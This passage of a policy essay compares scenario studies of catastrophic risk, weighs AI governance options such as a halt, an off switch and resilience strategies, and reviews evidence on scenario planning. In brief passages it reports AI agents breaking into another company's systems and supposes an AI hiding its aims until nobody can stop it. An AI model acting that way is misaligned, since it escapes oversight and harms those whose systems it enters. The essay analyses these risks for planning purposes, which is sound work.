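The headline about voluntary pauses turned out to be too sweeping. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But these voluntary pauses were short and came after serious incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for years because a test result reached a trigger.

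Planners should therefore ask who will pay for the response and whether whoever pays can cancel it. A law is harder to drop than a company policy, though a legislature can repeal it. Companies could also promise to pause if their main rivals do the same, with outside inspectors to check. Such a promise would be easier to keep than a promise to pause alone, but it would take effect only if the rivals agreed.

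### Which existential risks give usable warning

A warning is usable if it leaves enough time to complete the response. Large asteroids are the most favourable case, because once astronomers have found one, they can calculate its orbit years or decades ahead. A comet from the outer solar system might give much less notice, perhaps too little to design and launch a mission to deflect it. Climate change also develops over decades and leaves a long record of measurements, but its worst effects could still come with poor warning if, for example, an ice sheet passed the point of no return long before anyone could detect it.

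Planners can see the risk of nuclear war grow as treaties lapse, forces go on higher alert and crises become more frequent. Those signs can give governments months or years to negotiate, but they don't show when a war will start. Once missiles are in the air, leaders may have less than half an hour to respond. Acting that quickly on a signal is dangerous because the signal may be false, as in Kahn's story of the faulty radar. Slow signposts that prompt diplomacy are therefore safer than fast ones that prompt a military response.

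A natural epidemic usually begins in one place, so people elsewhere can have some warning. An attacker who released an engineered pathogen in many cities at once, with a long delay before symptoms, could remove most of that warning. Better surveillance after the release may come too late, so planners can instead watch the conditions that make such an attack possible, such as the cost of making DNA to order.

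A lasting dictatorship may develop slowly and in public, so there would be plenty of signs. But the people gaining power may also control the courts, the police or the inspectorate that is supposed to respond, and a trigger is of little use if the people it would restrain decide whether it applies.

Advanced AI could fall anywhere in this range, and nobody has shown where it will. If systems improve gradually and dangerous behaviour appears first in weak ones, governments will see accidents they can learn from, and the break-in at Hugging Face may be one. If a system hides its aims until nobody can stop it, or if automated research produces a sudden jump in ability, there may be no usable warning.

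A plan can use triggers for the gradual version, but safeguards against the sudden one have to be in place before the system exists. The foundation would therefore divide its budget according to how much warning it is likely to get of each danger. It can hold back money for dangers that develop slowly, provided it can spend the money fast enough when signs appear, but holding back money for a danger that may come without warning only delays protection.

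## What published scenario studies of catastrophic risk recommend

To divide its budget according to how much warning each danger gives, the foundation would need a study that compares the dangers. The US Congress required a similar study in 2022, when it ordered the federal government to assess the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. RAND carried out the assessment. Several later studies cover only AI and disagree about whether governments should prepare to stop its development or to live through it.

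### Six hazards side by side

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, asked how likely six hazards are, how much harm they could do, whether the risk will change over the next decade, and what could reduce it. Robert Lempert, who helped develop Robust Decision Making, was on the team, and one section explains why the team did not focus on probabilities. They still gave figures where they could:

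| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supereruption of a volcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, but the geological record is incomplete |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good temperature predictions for the near term, weaker for later decades |
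| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

By these figures, a supereruption is nearly 700 times as likely in any year as the impact of a 3 km asteroid, but it is not necessarily the greater existential risk. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so at this rate it has lived through about 20 supereruptions, and another would probably not end it. Our survival is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because we could not have observed the alternative. The impact of a 3 km asteroid could cause extinction, and humans have probably never faced one.

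Where to spend money depends on what can be done about each hazard as well as how often it occurs. Astronomers can search for asteroids, and engineers have experimental ways of deflecting them. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so the remaining options are warnings, evacuation and supplies for survivors.

Counting past events is a poor way to estimate the risk from nuclear war or AI, because that risk depends on what people decide to do. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war range from negligible to over 80%, so they cannot show whether it is more or less likely than a supereruption, which has a chance of about 0.7% per century. They also don't measure the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. According to the assessment's summary, severe ecological damage after a nuclear war could result in human extinction, while a section heading in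 its chapter on nuclear war states that this is unlikely. Both can be true, but someone who read only the summary might be more alarmed than the team was.

Willis and colleagues compared the hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them by probability multiplied by harm. They recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate, funding research where it isn't, and adapting the planning itself to uncertainties that no research will resolve.

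This order suits volcanoes, since the chance of a supereruption during ten years spent improving monitoring is less than 0.1%. It suits AI much less well, because the evidence on AI is the poorest of the six. A government that waited for adequate evidence would leave AI until last, even though it might be the first of these dangers to arrive. The advice on unresolvable uncertainty is presumably meant for such cases.

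The list of countermeasures has a similar gap. For AI, it includes developing safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to withdraw a system that causes harm. But Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because nobody knows how a catastrophe would unfold. This seems to be a mistake. A city whose power grid fails needs generators and clean water whether an AI system or a storm caused the failure, so uncertainty about the cause is a reason to prepare in general ways, at least for catastrophes that leave someone able to respond.

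In their assessment, Willis and colleagues list hazards and countermeasures but do not test rival strategies against different futures. Their recommendations depend most on research producing usable evidence before governments have to act.

### An off switch for AI

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they ask how governments could respond to AI that outperforms human experts at every cognitive task. They describe four trajectories:

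| Trajectory | What governments do |
|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, then agree to halt the most advanced work |
| US National Project | The United States races to build advanced AI and take control of its development everywhere |
| Light-Touch | Leave AI companies mostly alone, much as in 2025 |
| Threat of Sabotage | Slow one another down by sabotaging AI projects, or threatening to |

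"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" argues that every trajectory except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, whether from loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers, or a lasting authoritarian regime.

These trajectories are partly strategies for the American government, which could choose to start a national project, but they are scenarios for a small charity. Barnett and Scher mostly hold the technology fixed, expecting it soon and considering it likely to end in catastrophe by default. Their preference for a halt depends on that assumption. Someone who expects AI to be easy to align would see a halt as a long delay to useful technology, as the earlier grids of arrival date and difficulty showed.

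The case for preparing for a halt is stronger than the case for halting. Suppose an official thinks there is only a 10% chance that a halt will be needed. If preparation would raise the chance of a successful halt from 5% to 45%, it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 × 0.40, or four percentage points, which is a large gain even though the official doubts a halt will be needed.

However, a system that can shut down AI anywhere also gives power to whoever controls it. If there were a 5% chance that a government would use it to make its own rule permanent, the system would do more harm than good. It might also lead companies to rush to finish their work before it came into operation. The official would therefore need to know who controls the system, who can overrule them, and how it could later be dismantled.

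### Riding out the transition

In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) ask how the United States can avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They worry that countries will take reckless risks because they expect the first one to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

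The idea comes from the Cold War. When a country has missiles that can survive a surprise attack, its rival gains less by striking first, and its own leaders can wait before firing. Similarly, a country that could withstand the first military uses of a rival's advanced AI would have less reason to cut corners on safety or attack the rival's laboratories.

Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have argued for deterrence by "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which great powers threaten to disable one another's dangerous AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply essay, rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Barnett and Scher also consider the sabotage trajectory too dangerous, though they favour a halt and the essay does not.

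Rideout's standard of success is that the United States avoids strategic disaster and its leaders keep their long-term options. This is narrower than existential security. Countermeasures against a rival's weapons would help if China used AI to attack Taiwan, but might do little about an AI system that no government controlled. Resilient infrastructure could help in both cases, unless the attacker was overwhelmingly capable. The strategy is therefore robust to who reaches AGI first and when, but less clearly to how hard AI is to control.

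Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also relies on any lead in AI being small enough for the country behind to survive. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, objects that if AGI can improve itself, resilience may only postpone defeat. The objection is sound. If AI capability doubles every year, a country that is six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability, but if it doubles every month, that country has less than 2%. The strategy makes much more sense if capability doubles yearly.

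*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), by another RAND author, makes an economic argument for resilience. It describes four hypothetical futures, deliberately concentrating on cases between abundance and extinction. AI brings large benefits in all four, but the amount of damage AI systems cause varies. Jackson argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later but manages accidents better could end up ahead.

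For example, suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 5 to accidents. A follower starts three years later, gains the same 10 units a year, and loses only 2. Eight years after the leader starts, both have accumulated 40 units (8 × 5 for the leader and 5 × 8 for the follower), and from then on the follower is ahead. Like Rideout, this calculation assumes that the leader can't use its three-year head start to shut everyone else out.

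### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

Most of these studies do not give ministers a list of what to build. Capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use, starts by identifying the abilities a government would need across many crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI.

Their example of the problem is the British government, whose risk register ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They argue that governments can work out what a response would require more easily than they can rank the risks. RAND made the opposite judgement when its assessment marked AI response as not applicable.

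Their method has four steps:

1. Collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations.
2. List capabilities as an action applied to a target. "Contain" and "deployment" together mean cutting off an AI system that is already in use. Their full list has 65 capabilities.
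3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters ask whether it meets a need, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and the harm it would do to others.
4. Apply a decision rule to the ratings to produce a short list.

The choice of questions matters because a lopsided set of scenarios produces a lopsided list. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used were about terrorism, for instance. (Eight combinations in four classes should give 32 AI scenarios, but the planned table has 28 and one of the charts covers 29.)

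Mengesha and colleagues propose two tests for deciding which capabilities to build. The first is whether a capability is valuable across many futures, for which they count the scenarios where it meets a need, is at least partly effective and does no severe harm. The second is whether it gives cheap protection against the worst futures, for which they count the catastrophic scenarios where it is at least partly effective and has no substitute.

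These tests can favour different capabilities. Suppose a coordination office would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point in all 28 scenarios, while the ability to shut down data centres would raise it by 20 points in four scenarios and do nothing in the rest. The office helps in more scenarios, but if all 28 are equally likely, the shutdown capability raises the average chance of survival by nearly three points, compared with one for the office.

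The team found a similar split in its pilot. Mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. But when the team counted only the scenarios in which a capability could change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions passed in 4% and cutting off deployed AI systems passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

The capabilities that only existential scenarios required all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A government that developed them as a precaution would have much of what Barnett and Scher want for an off switch, at least within its own borders.

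In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were essential. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 28%. Governments could therefore spend a great deal on preparation and see little benefit until they closed the last gaps.

These results are only illustrative. The team did the rating itself and covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. The test for cheap protection leaves out the price of a capability, and the rating for harm treats any purely financial cost as low, so a $10 million system and a $10 billion one could score the same. The method's most important assumption is that crises leave enough time to respond, and it does not cover when a government should invest.

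### Why strategists disagree

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that the polarised debate over AGI strategy neglects what both sides need. To benefit from AI, they argue, humanity needs a way of living alongside it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security system that keeps rival powers stable enough to build that way of living.

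Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese translation of the paper at Fudan University, describes the two camps as people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. Yuan was most struck by the paper's claim that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid losing the ability to decide their own course.

This helps explain why the camps talk past each other. Someone who mainly fears a rival state tends to ask whether a proposal would weaken their country, while someone who mainly fears AI asks whether people could still control the technology. The first person will see a treaty that addresses only control of AI as naive, and the second will see an arms programme that addresses only national strength as reckless. Predd, Baker and colleagues say the two requirements depend on each other, so a strategy has to meet both.

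But people can agree on both requirements and still disagree about what to do. Barnett and Scher could present an off switch as the security system, and Frelinger and Mueller could say the same of Rideout. Both pairs also want to keep options open, but Barnett and Scher want to keep the option of stopping AI, while Frelinger and Mueller want American leaders to have choices in a world that already has it. Creating those choices may remove the option of stopping AI.

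The table compares the five main studies:

| Study | Futures considered | Success | Recommendation | Depends most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Six hazards over 30 years | Less risk to civilisation | Plan where evidence is good and do research where it is poor | Evidence arriving before governments must act |
| Barnett and Scher | Four government responses to AI | No extinction, great-power war or lasting tyranny | Build the ability to halt AI, then halt | Advanced AI being very dangerous by default |
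| Frelinger and Mueller | Any course towards AGI | The United States avoids disaster and keeps its options | Build resilience and countermeasures | Followers being able to survive the leader's advantage |
| Mengesha and colleagues | 28 AI crises | A useful response in many crises and in the worst | Fix coordination first, then fill other gaps | Crises leaving time to respond |
| Predd, Baker and colleagues | Rival powers in a world with advanced AI | People keep meaningful control | Build coexistence and global security together | Rivals preferring stability to a chance of winning |

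### Measures that recur

Most of these studies recommend some form of monitoring, response capacity and international contact, as do Sarma and colleagues in their advice on preparing for an uncertain arrival date. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports, as a common finding across its research, that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. Agreement among different researchers does not by itself show that these measures are robust.

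The researchers are less independent than they look. Benjamin Boudreaux and Edward Geist worked on both the 2024 assessment and *Finding Common Ground*, and Frelinger, Mueller and Jackson also published with RAND. Mengesha and colleagues work elsewhere but took much of their method from earlier RAND studies. The agreement among all these researchers is some evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected teams would be.

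The measures may also recur because nobody has a reason to oppose them. One way to check is to make each measure more specific and see whether people still agree. Everyone might support "monitoring AI", for example, but that agreement would hide much of the original dispute. An inspector enforcing a halt needs access to American data centres as well as Chinese ones, while a general following Rideout mainly needs intelligence about rivals and would probably object to foreign inspectors in American laboratories.

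Planners can also look for a future in which a measure does harm. A government that learns through better intelligence that a rival is close to AGI might attack it out of fear. A dictator could use emergency powers over computing to silence opponents. Monitoring and response capacity are therefore robust only if rules limit who may use them and for what.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues could not settle the matter, because nearly every scenario in its library is a crisis, so response capacity is almost never wasted. The team also compared its scenarios with five futures that the British government had written for 2030. Each scenario fitted at least two of them, and the team concluded that preparing would be a no-regret choice. That conclusion is too strong, because a scenario that fits two futures may not occur in the other three, and only about 14% of the scenarios fitted the future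 with slow progress.

Some of the recurring measures remain useful when made specific. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check in advance which contacts in companies and allied governments they would rely on. These steps would cost little even if no crisis came, and they would help whether the government later chose a halt or Rideout. They are also uncontroversial, but they still haven't been done. In the British government, for example, nobody is clearly responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. A small foundation may do more good by funding such neglected work than by joining a dispute it has little power to settle.

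"Resilience" also covers measures with different effects. Backup power for hospitals would help in a war, a cyberattack or a severe storm. Backup data centres would help AI development survive an attack, but they would also make that development harder to stop. According to the unsigned review, Rideout includes dispersing and duplicating infrastructure. If the United States spread its AI computing over 200 protected sites, an inspectorate sized for 20 would need to be much larger.

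### Which parameter produces the conflict

The conflict between a halt and Rideout comes mainly from uncertainty about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and about how large and lasting an advantage the first country to build it would gain.

RAND has described a study that treats the race to artificial general intelligence as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The study also considered the possibility that both governments decide the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of this kind to include existential risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

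In a simple model, two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, uncertain about both the risk of catastrophe and the other's choice. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth *F* and the other loses *F*. If at least one races, there is a probability *c* of a catastrophe in which each country loses *C*. If a government believes the other country will hold back with probability *q*, its expected value is *qF* − *cC* from racing and −(1 − *q*)(*F* + *cC*) from holding back. Holding back is better when *q* is greater than *F*/(*cC*).

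The table gives the trust each government would need if a catastrophe cost 1,000 units:

| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Advantage worth 20 | Advantage worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Race regardless | Race regardless |
| 4% | Hold back if *q* is above 50% | Race regardless |
| 40% | Hold back if *q* is above 5% | Hold back if *q* is above 50% |

Two advisers who agree about the other country's intentions can therefore recommend opposite strategies. In two of the table's six cells, inspectors who raised *q* from 30% to 80% would change the government's decision. In three others, the government would race even if it were certain that the other country would hold back, and in the last it would hold back even without inspectors.

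Rideout tries to reduce *F*, because a resilient country loses less by falling behind. In this model, reducing *F* also makes a mutual halt easier to reach, although Frelinger and Mueller do not aim for one. If the advantage fell from 200 to 20, a government that saw a 4% risk of catastrophe would no longer race regardless. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to favour some kinds of resilience, though they would still object to protecting data centres so well that nobody could enforce the agreement.

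The model treats the two countries as identical. Participants in an expert meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against seeing American and Chinese competition over AI as a simple or symmetric race. If one government puts the risk at 40% and the other at 1%, inspections alone will not produce a halt, because the second government would race even if it trusted the first completely. It would first have to change its mind about the danger or about how much it would gain by winning.

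Those two beliefs are also connected. If nobody can control advanced AI, the country that builds it first gains no lasting advantage, because the system would not serve that country's interests. Evidence that control methods fail would therefore raise *c* and reduce *F*, and both changes would strengthen the case for a halt. Evidence that the methods work would do the reverse and weaken that case, but it could also intensify the race, which is when Rideout would be most useful.

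Response capacity does not resolve this conflict. Mengesha and colleagues included a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race", and none of the 13 capabilities they rated was indispensable in it. They suggest that either their list is missing something or an emergency response cannot solve the problem. If the second is true, governments have to address the danger of a decisive winner before anyone wins, either by agreement or by reducing what the winner would gain.

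## Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Governments that use scenarios to choose between a halt and a resilience strategy are assuming that scenarios help people choose well. Scenarios might make people less overconfident, lead them to choose different strategies, or produce better outcomes, but evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, a trustee of the foundation could become less sure about when the technology will arrive and still approve the same grant, or could switch to a worse one.

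Researchers have rarely tested whether scenario planning improves decisions, although planners have used scenarios since the 1950s. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments in the literature on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, and all three used students as participants.

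### Confidence and framing

People are overconfident if they are right less often than they expect to be. Suppose a manager estimates 100 quantities, giving a range for each that she is 90% sure contains the true value. About 90 of the ranges should contain their true values. If only 60 do, her ranges are too narrow.

Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), tested whether scenarios widen the ranges people give in forecasts. MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares for a business issue they had chosen, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. But the experiment had no control group, so they might have become less confident just from thinking about the question for longer.

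Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and found the opposite. Their psychology undergraduates made 50-year forecasts of, for example, world population and the murder rate in Chicago, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject.

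Phadnis and colleagues then studied people who advise on real decisions. They ran one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where shipping executives, officials and other experts invited by the agencies assessed possible investments for the next 30 years. At an ocean port, the experts changed 69% of 285 judgements after working with several scenarios, revising either their advice or their confidence in it. Increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out, so the average was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% afterwards. At a state transport department, experts changed 55% of 343 judgements, again with no significant overall shift in confidence.

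So scenarios do not reliably make people more or less confident. Lower confidence is also not always an improvement, since a wider range is better only if the old one was too narrow. Nobody will know for decades whether the port experts' 81% confidence was justified.

The evidence on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, is somewhat better. For example, an official might approve a project described as having a "95% chance of safety" but reject it when it is described as having a "5% chance of disaster". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just worked through an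 elaborate method may overrate the result.

### A test of accuracy

The best test of whether scenario thinking improves accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics that began in 2011. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Nearly 1,600 people took part in this comparison in the first year, and each kind of training lasted about 45 minutes.

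Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid some common errors, such as predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Forecasters who received either training beat those who received none, but probability training worked better.

The table averages the published Brier scores across three settings, in which forecasters worked alone, saw other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. A Brier score measures the squared error of a forecast. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

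| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

On these averages, scenario training helped mainly in the first week, when forecasters knew least about the question. Imagining other outcomes is presumably most useful before the news has ruled many of them out, and planners working on existential risk are always at that early stage. They also have few base rates, so probability training might have less of an advantage for them.

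However, a 45-minute lesson is not a scenario exercise, and this one combined scenario thinking with warnings about bias, so we cannot tell from the results which part helped. The results still show that planners should compare a scenario exercise with other uses of the same time, since doing better than no training is a low standard.

### Different choices

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several competing objectives. According to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project description of the same name, the fishery was hypothetical, and one version of the tool gave best-estimate probabilities while the other presented alternative scenarios.

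Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the scenario group's greater attention to the worst futures. Both groups had a tool to help them, so extra effort alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how likely the worst futures are. Suppose a cautious strategy yields 60 units of fish whatever happens, and a bolder one yields 80 in normal conditions but 20 if the stock collapses. The cautious strategy has the higher expected yield only if the chance of collapse is more than one-third. If everyone agreed the chance was 5%, scenarios that led people to choose caution would lower the expected yield. The result is more encouraging for scenario planning when nobody knows the odds or when a collapse would be permanent.

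Phadnis and colleagues also found that choices changed. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure.

| Option | Before the workshop | After several scenarios |
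|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The shift towards flexibility is large, but the 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, so the evidence for it is weaker than 351 independent pairs would provide. The study had no control group, and its questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible. After a day discussing uncertain futures, some experts may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. Unlike Shell's managers, the experts were also not accountable for their recommendations.

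Scenario planning may also change how people reach decisions. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016), a study of four companies, found that participants moved towards more intuitive decision-making styles. This could help managers who ignore anything they cannot measure, but it could be harmful in a field where people have no past cases from which to build intuition.

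### Results for firms

Shell's record is the usual evidence that scenario planning leads to better outcomes, but one company's success cannot show how often the method fails elsewhere. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND Europe wrote the underlying study. Lempert develops scenario methods himself, so he had little reason to understate the evidence for them.

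The review found only one study that measured how scenario planning affected organisations' performance. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) surveyed two British industries. Of the 28 water companies, 22 replied, and only five of those did not use scenarios. Scenario use was associated with rising returns on capital but also with worsening customer service, and the results were only weakly significant. With only five companies in the comparison group, one unusual company could change the result.

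The other industry was information technology consulting, where only 104 of about 2,000 firms used scenario planning. The researchers surveyed 50 users and 50 non-users, and the users had higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. The users also reported greater internal efficiency, which supports this objection. That result surprised the researchers because scenarios concern the world outside the firm, but if the users were better managed in general, that would explain both the efficiency and the profits.

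The European Environment Agency also found no study that went back to organisations after a scenario analysis and thoroughly tested whether their strategies had become more robust. Most case studies described a single success, so the published failures are especially useful. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), for example, described their own unsuccessful attempt to use scenarios with a company's senior managers. The threats were so serious, and the company's options so poor, that the managers avoided thinking about them.

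Participants' opinions do not reliably show whether a method improves decisions. In workshops at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, the Californian water supplier whose plan RAND had tested, researchers compared traditional scenarios, probability forecasts and scenarios that a computer had derived from the plan's failures. Participants found the traditional scenarios easiest to understand and most objective, but said they provided less of the information they needed. They rated the computer-derived scenarios, which were the hardest to explain, as most valuable for choosing among plans. An organiser who asked only whether people understood and trusted the scenarios would have kept the traditional ones.

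### When a good story seems too likely

Scenario planning can also make judgement worse. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied the "conjunction fallacy", in which people violate a basic rule of probability by judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy* describes a study in which policy experts estimated the chances of events in the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. On average, the experts gave the two-step story a higher probability than the single event.

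The two averages cannot both be right. If an invasion is 5% likely and would lead to a break in relations 40% of the time, the probability of an invasion that leads to a break is 2%. The probability of a break for any reason must be at least 2%, because it includes that case. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

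More charitably, the story may have reminded the second group of a real route to a break in relations that the first group had overlooked. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the second group's may have been reasonable. Scenarios are useful because they bring such neglected possibilities to mind. Schoemaker suggests that scenario planning works partly by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. But the two biases may differ in size, so a very vivid story could lead people who had neglected a danger to overestimate it.

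Planners can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a risk because each story about it is improbable, even though the combined probability may be much higher. If a catastrophe could happen in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.5%, the total risk would be 10%.

When people judge several scenarios one at a time, they may find each plausible enough to give it a substantial probability. The total can then exceed 100%, even if only one of the scenarios can happen. Mellers and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, warned against this error in their scenario training.

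Suppose the foundation's trustees read four stories about the new technology. It arrives early in the first story and late in the other three, each time for a different reason. The trustees give the stories probabilities of 45%, 35%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 130%. If they scale these down to total 100%, early arrival drops from 45% to about 35%. By the thresholds worked out earlier, they should split the money at 45% but put all of it into the inspectorate at 35%, so they could make the wrong grant if they don't check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

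### The effect of seeing only one scenario

The transport workshops suggest another danger, which is that experts who work with only one scenario may shift their judgements to suit it. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one scenario for the morning and questioned the experts again before they saw the others. At the port, the experts had by then changed 71% of their judgements. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. For investments that the group had found wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% for all changed judgements.

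The experts were advising on the next 30 years, not just on the scenario, which gave them no evidence that its future was the likely one. The link is partly circular, because the same experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful. A minister who reads only one detailed narrative, such as *AI 2027*, could be influenced as the experts were.

Experts who were already certain of their advice changed it much less often, about 37% of the time at the port. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on the people whose confidence planners most want to test. But these experts may have had good reasons to be certain, in which case a scenario should not have changed their minds.

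Organisers can influence scenarios through the information they give participants beforehand. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Giving participants real but one-sided views of the business environment at the start could greatly change how they saw the future and what scenarios they developed. An AI exercise that opens with a briefing on recent accidents may therefore produce different scenarios from one that opens with a briefing on medical advances, even if everything in both briefings is true.

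### Reducing the harm

Planners can reduce these errors by showing participants all the scenarios side by side before asking for a recommendation. The scenarios should be about equally long and detailed, so that the best-written one does not seem the most likely. Planners can also ask for probabilities before anyone reads the scenarios. If a trustee's estimate of early arrival rises from 30% to 50% after reading them, she should be able to name what she learned, such as a research shortcut she had not considered. If she cannot, the storytelling probably caused the rise.

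Participants should check that probabilities for exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, including some probability for futures that nobody has described. If the total is higher, scaling every number down assumes that people exaggerated every story in the same proportion. It is better to divide the probability between broad outcomes first, such as early and late arrival, and then divide each share among the stories for that outcome. Writing three detailed stories of late arrival then cannot make late arrival seem more likely.

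Outsiders should also look for futures that the scenarios miss, because people who build a set of scenarios together tend to share blind spots. In 1999 a US commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies and found that they mostly extrapolated current concerns. In another comparison, only half of 22 scenario studies included a sharp break with the past, and none of the model-based studies did. The outsiders should list the futures that worry them before they hear the organisers' briefing, because it may influence them. They should also explain how each future could come about, so that the planners can add a specific scenario instead of just "something unexpected".

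### How much applies to existential risk

Most of these studies concern students, managers and firms. The tournament's questions stayed open for at most a little over a year, and the transport experts looked 30 years ahead but have not yet seen the results. No one in these studies was deciding how to prevent extinction. The same errors will probably still affect such decisions, because people estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic also find some stories more vivid than others. The errors may well be worse, since people seldom get the feedback they would need to correct a bad estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe.

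These benefits may not carry over easily to existential risk. Greater attention to worst cases is more valuable when they are permanent, but nearly every existential risk scenario contains a terrible outcome, so comparing the scenarios may do little to show which one deserves money. A preference for flexibility could also lead the foundation's trustees to put off the inspectorate, which takes fifteen years to set up, until it is too late.

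Participants in existential risk exercises may avoid thinking about threats they can't meet, as the company managers did. These risks are larger than anything those managers faced, and most organisations can do little about them alone. Planners should therefore pair each disaster scenario with an action participants have the power to take, such as changing one grant or one rule.
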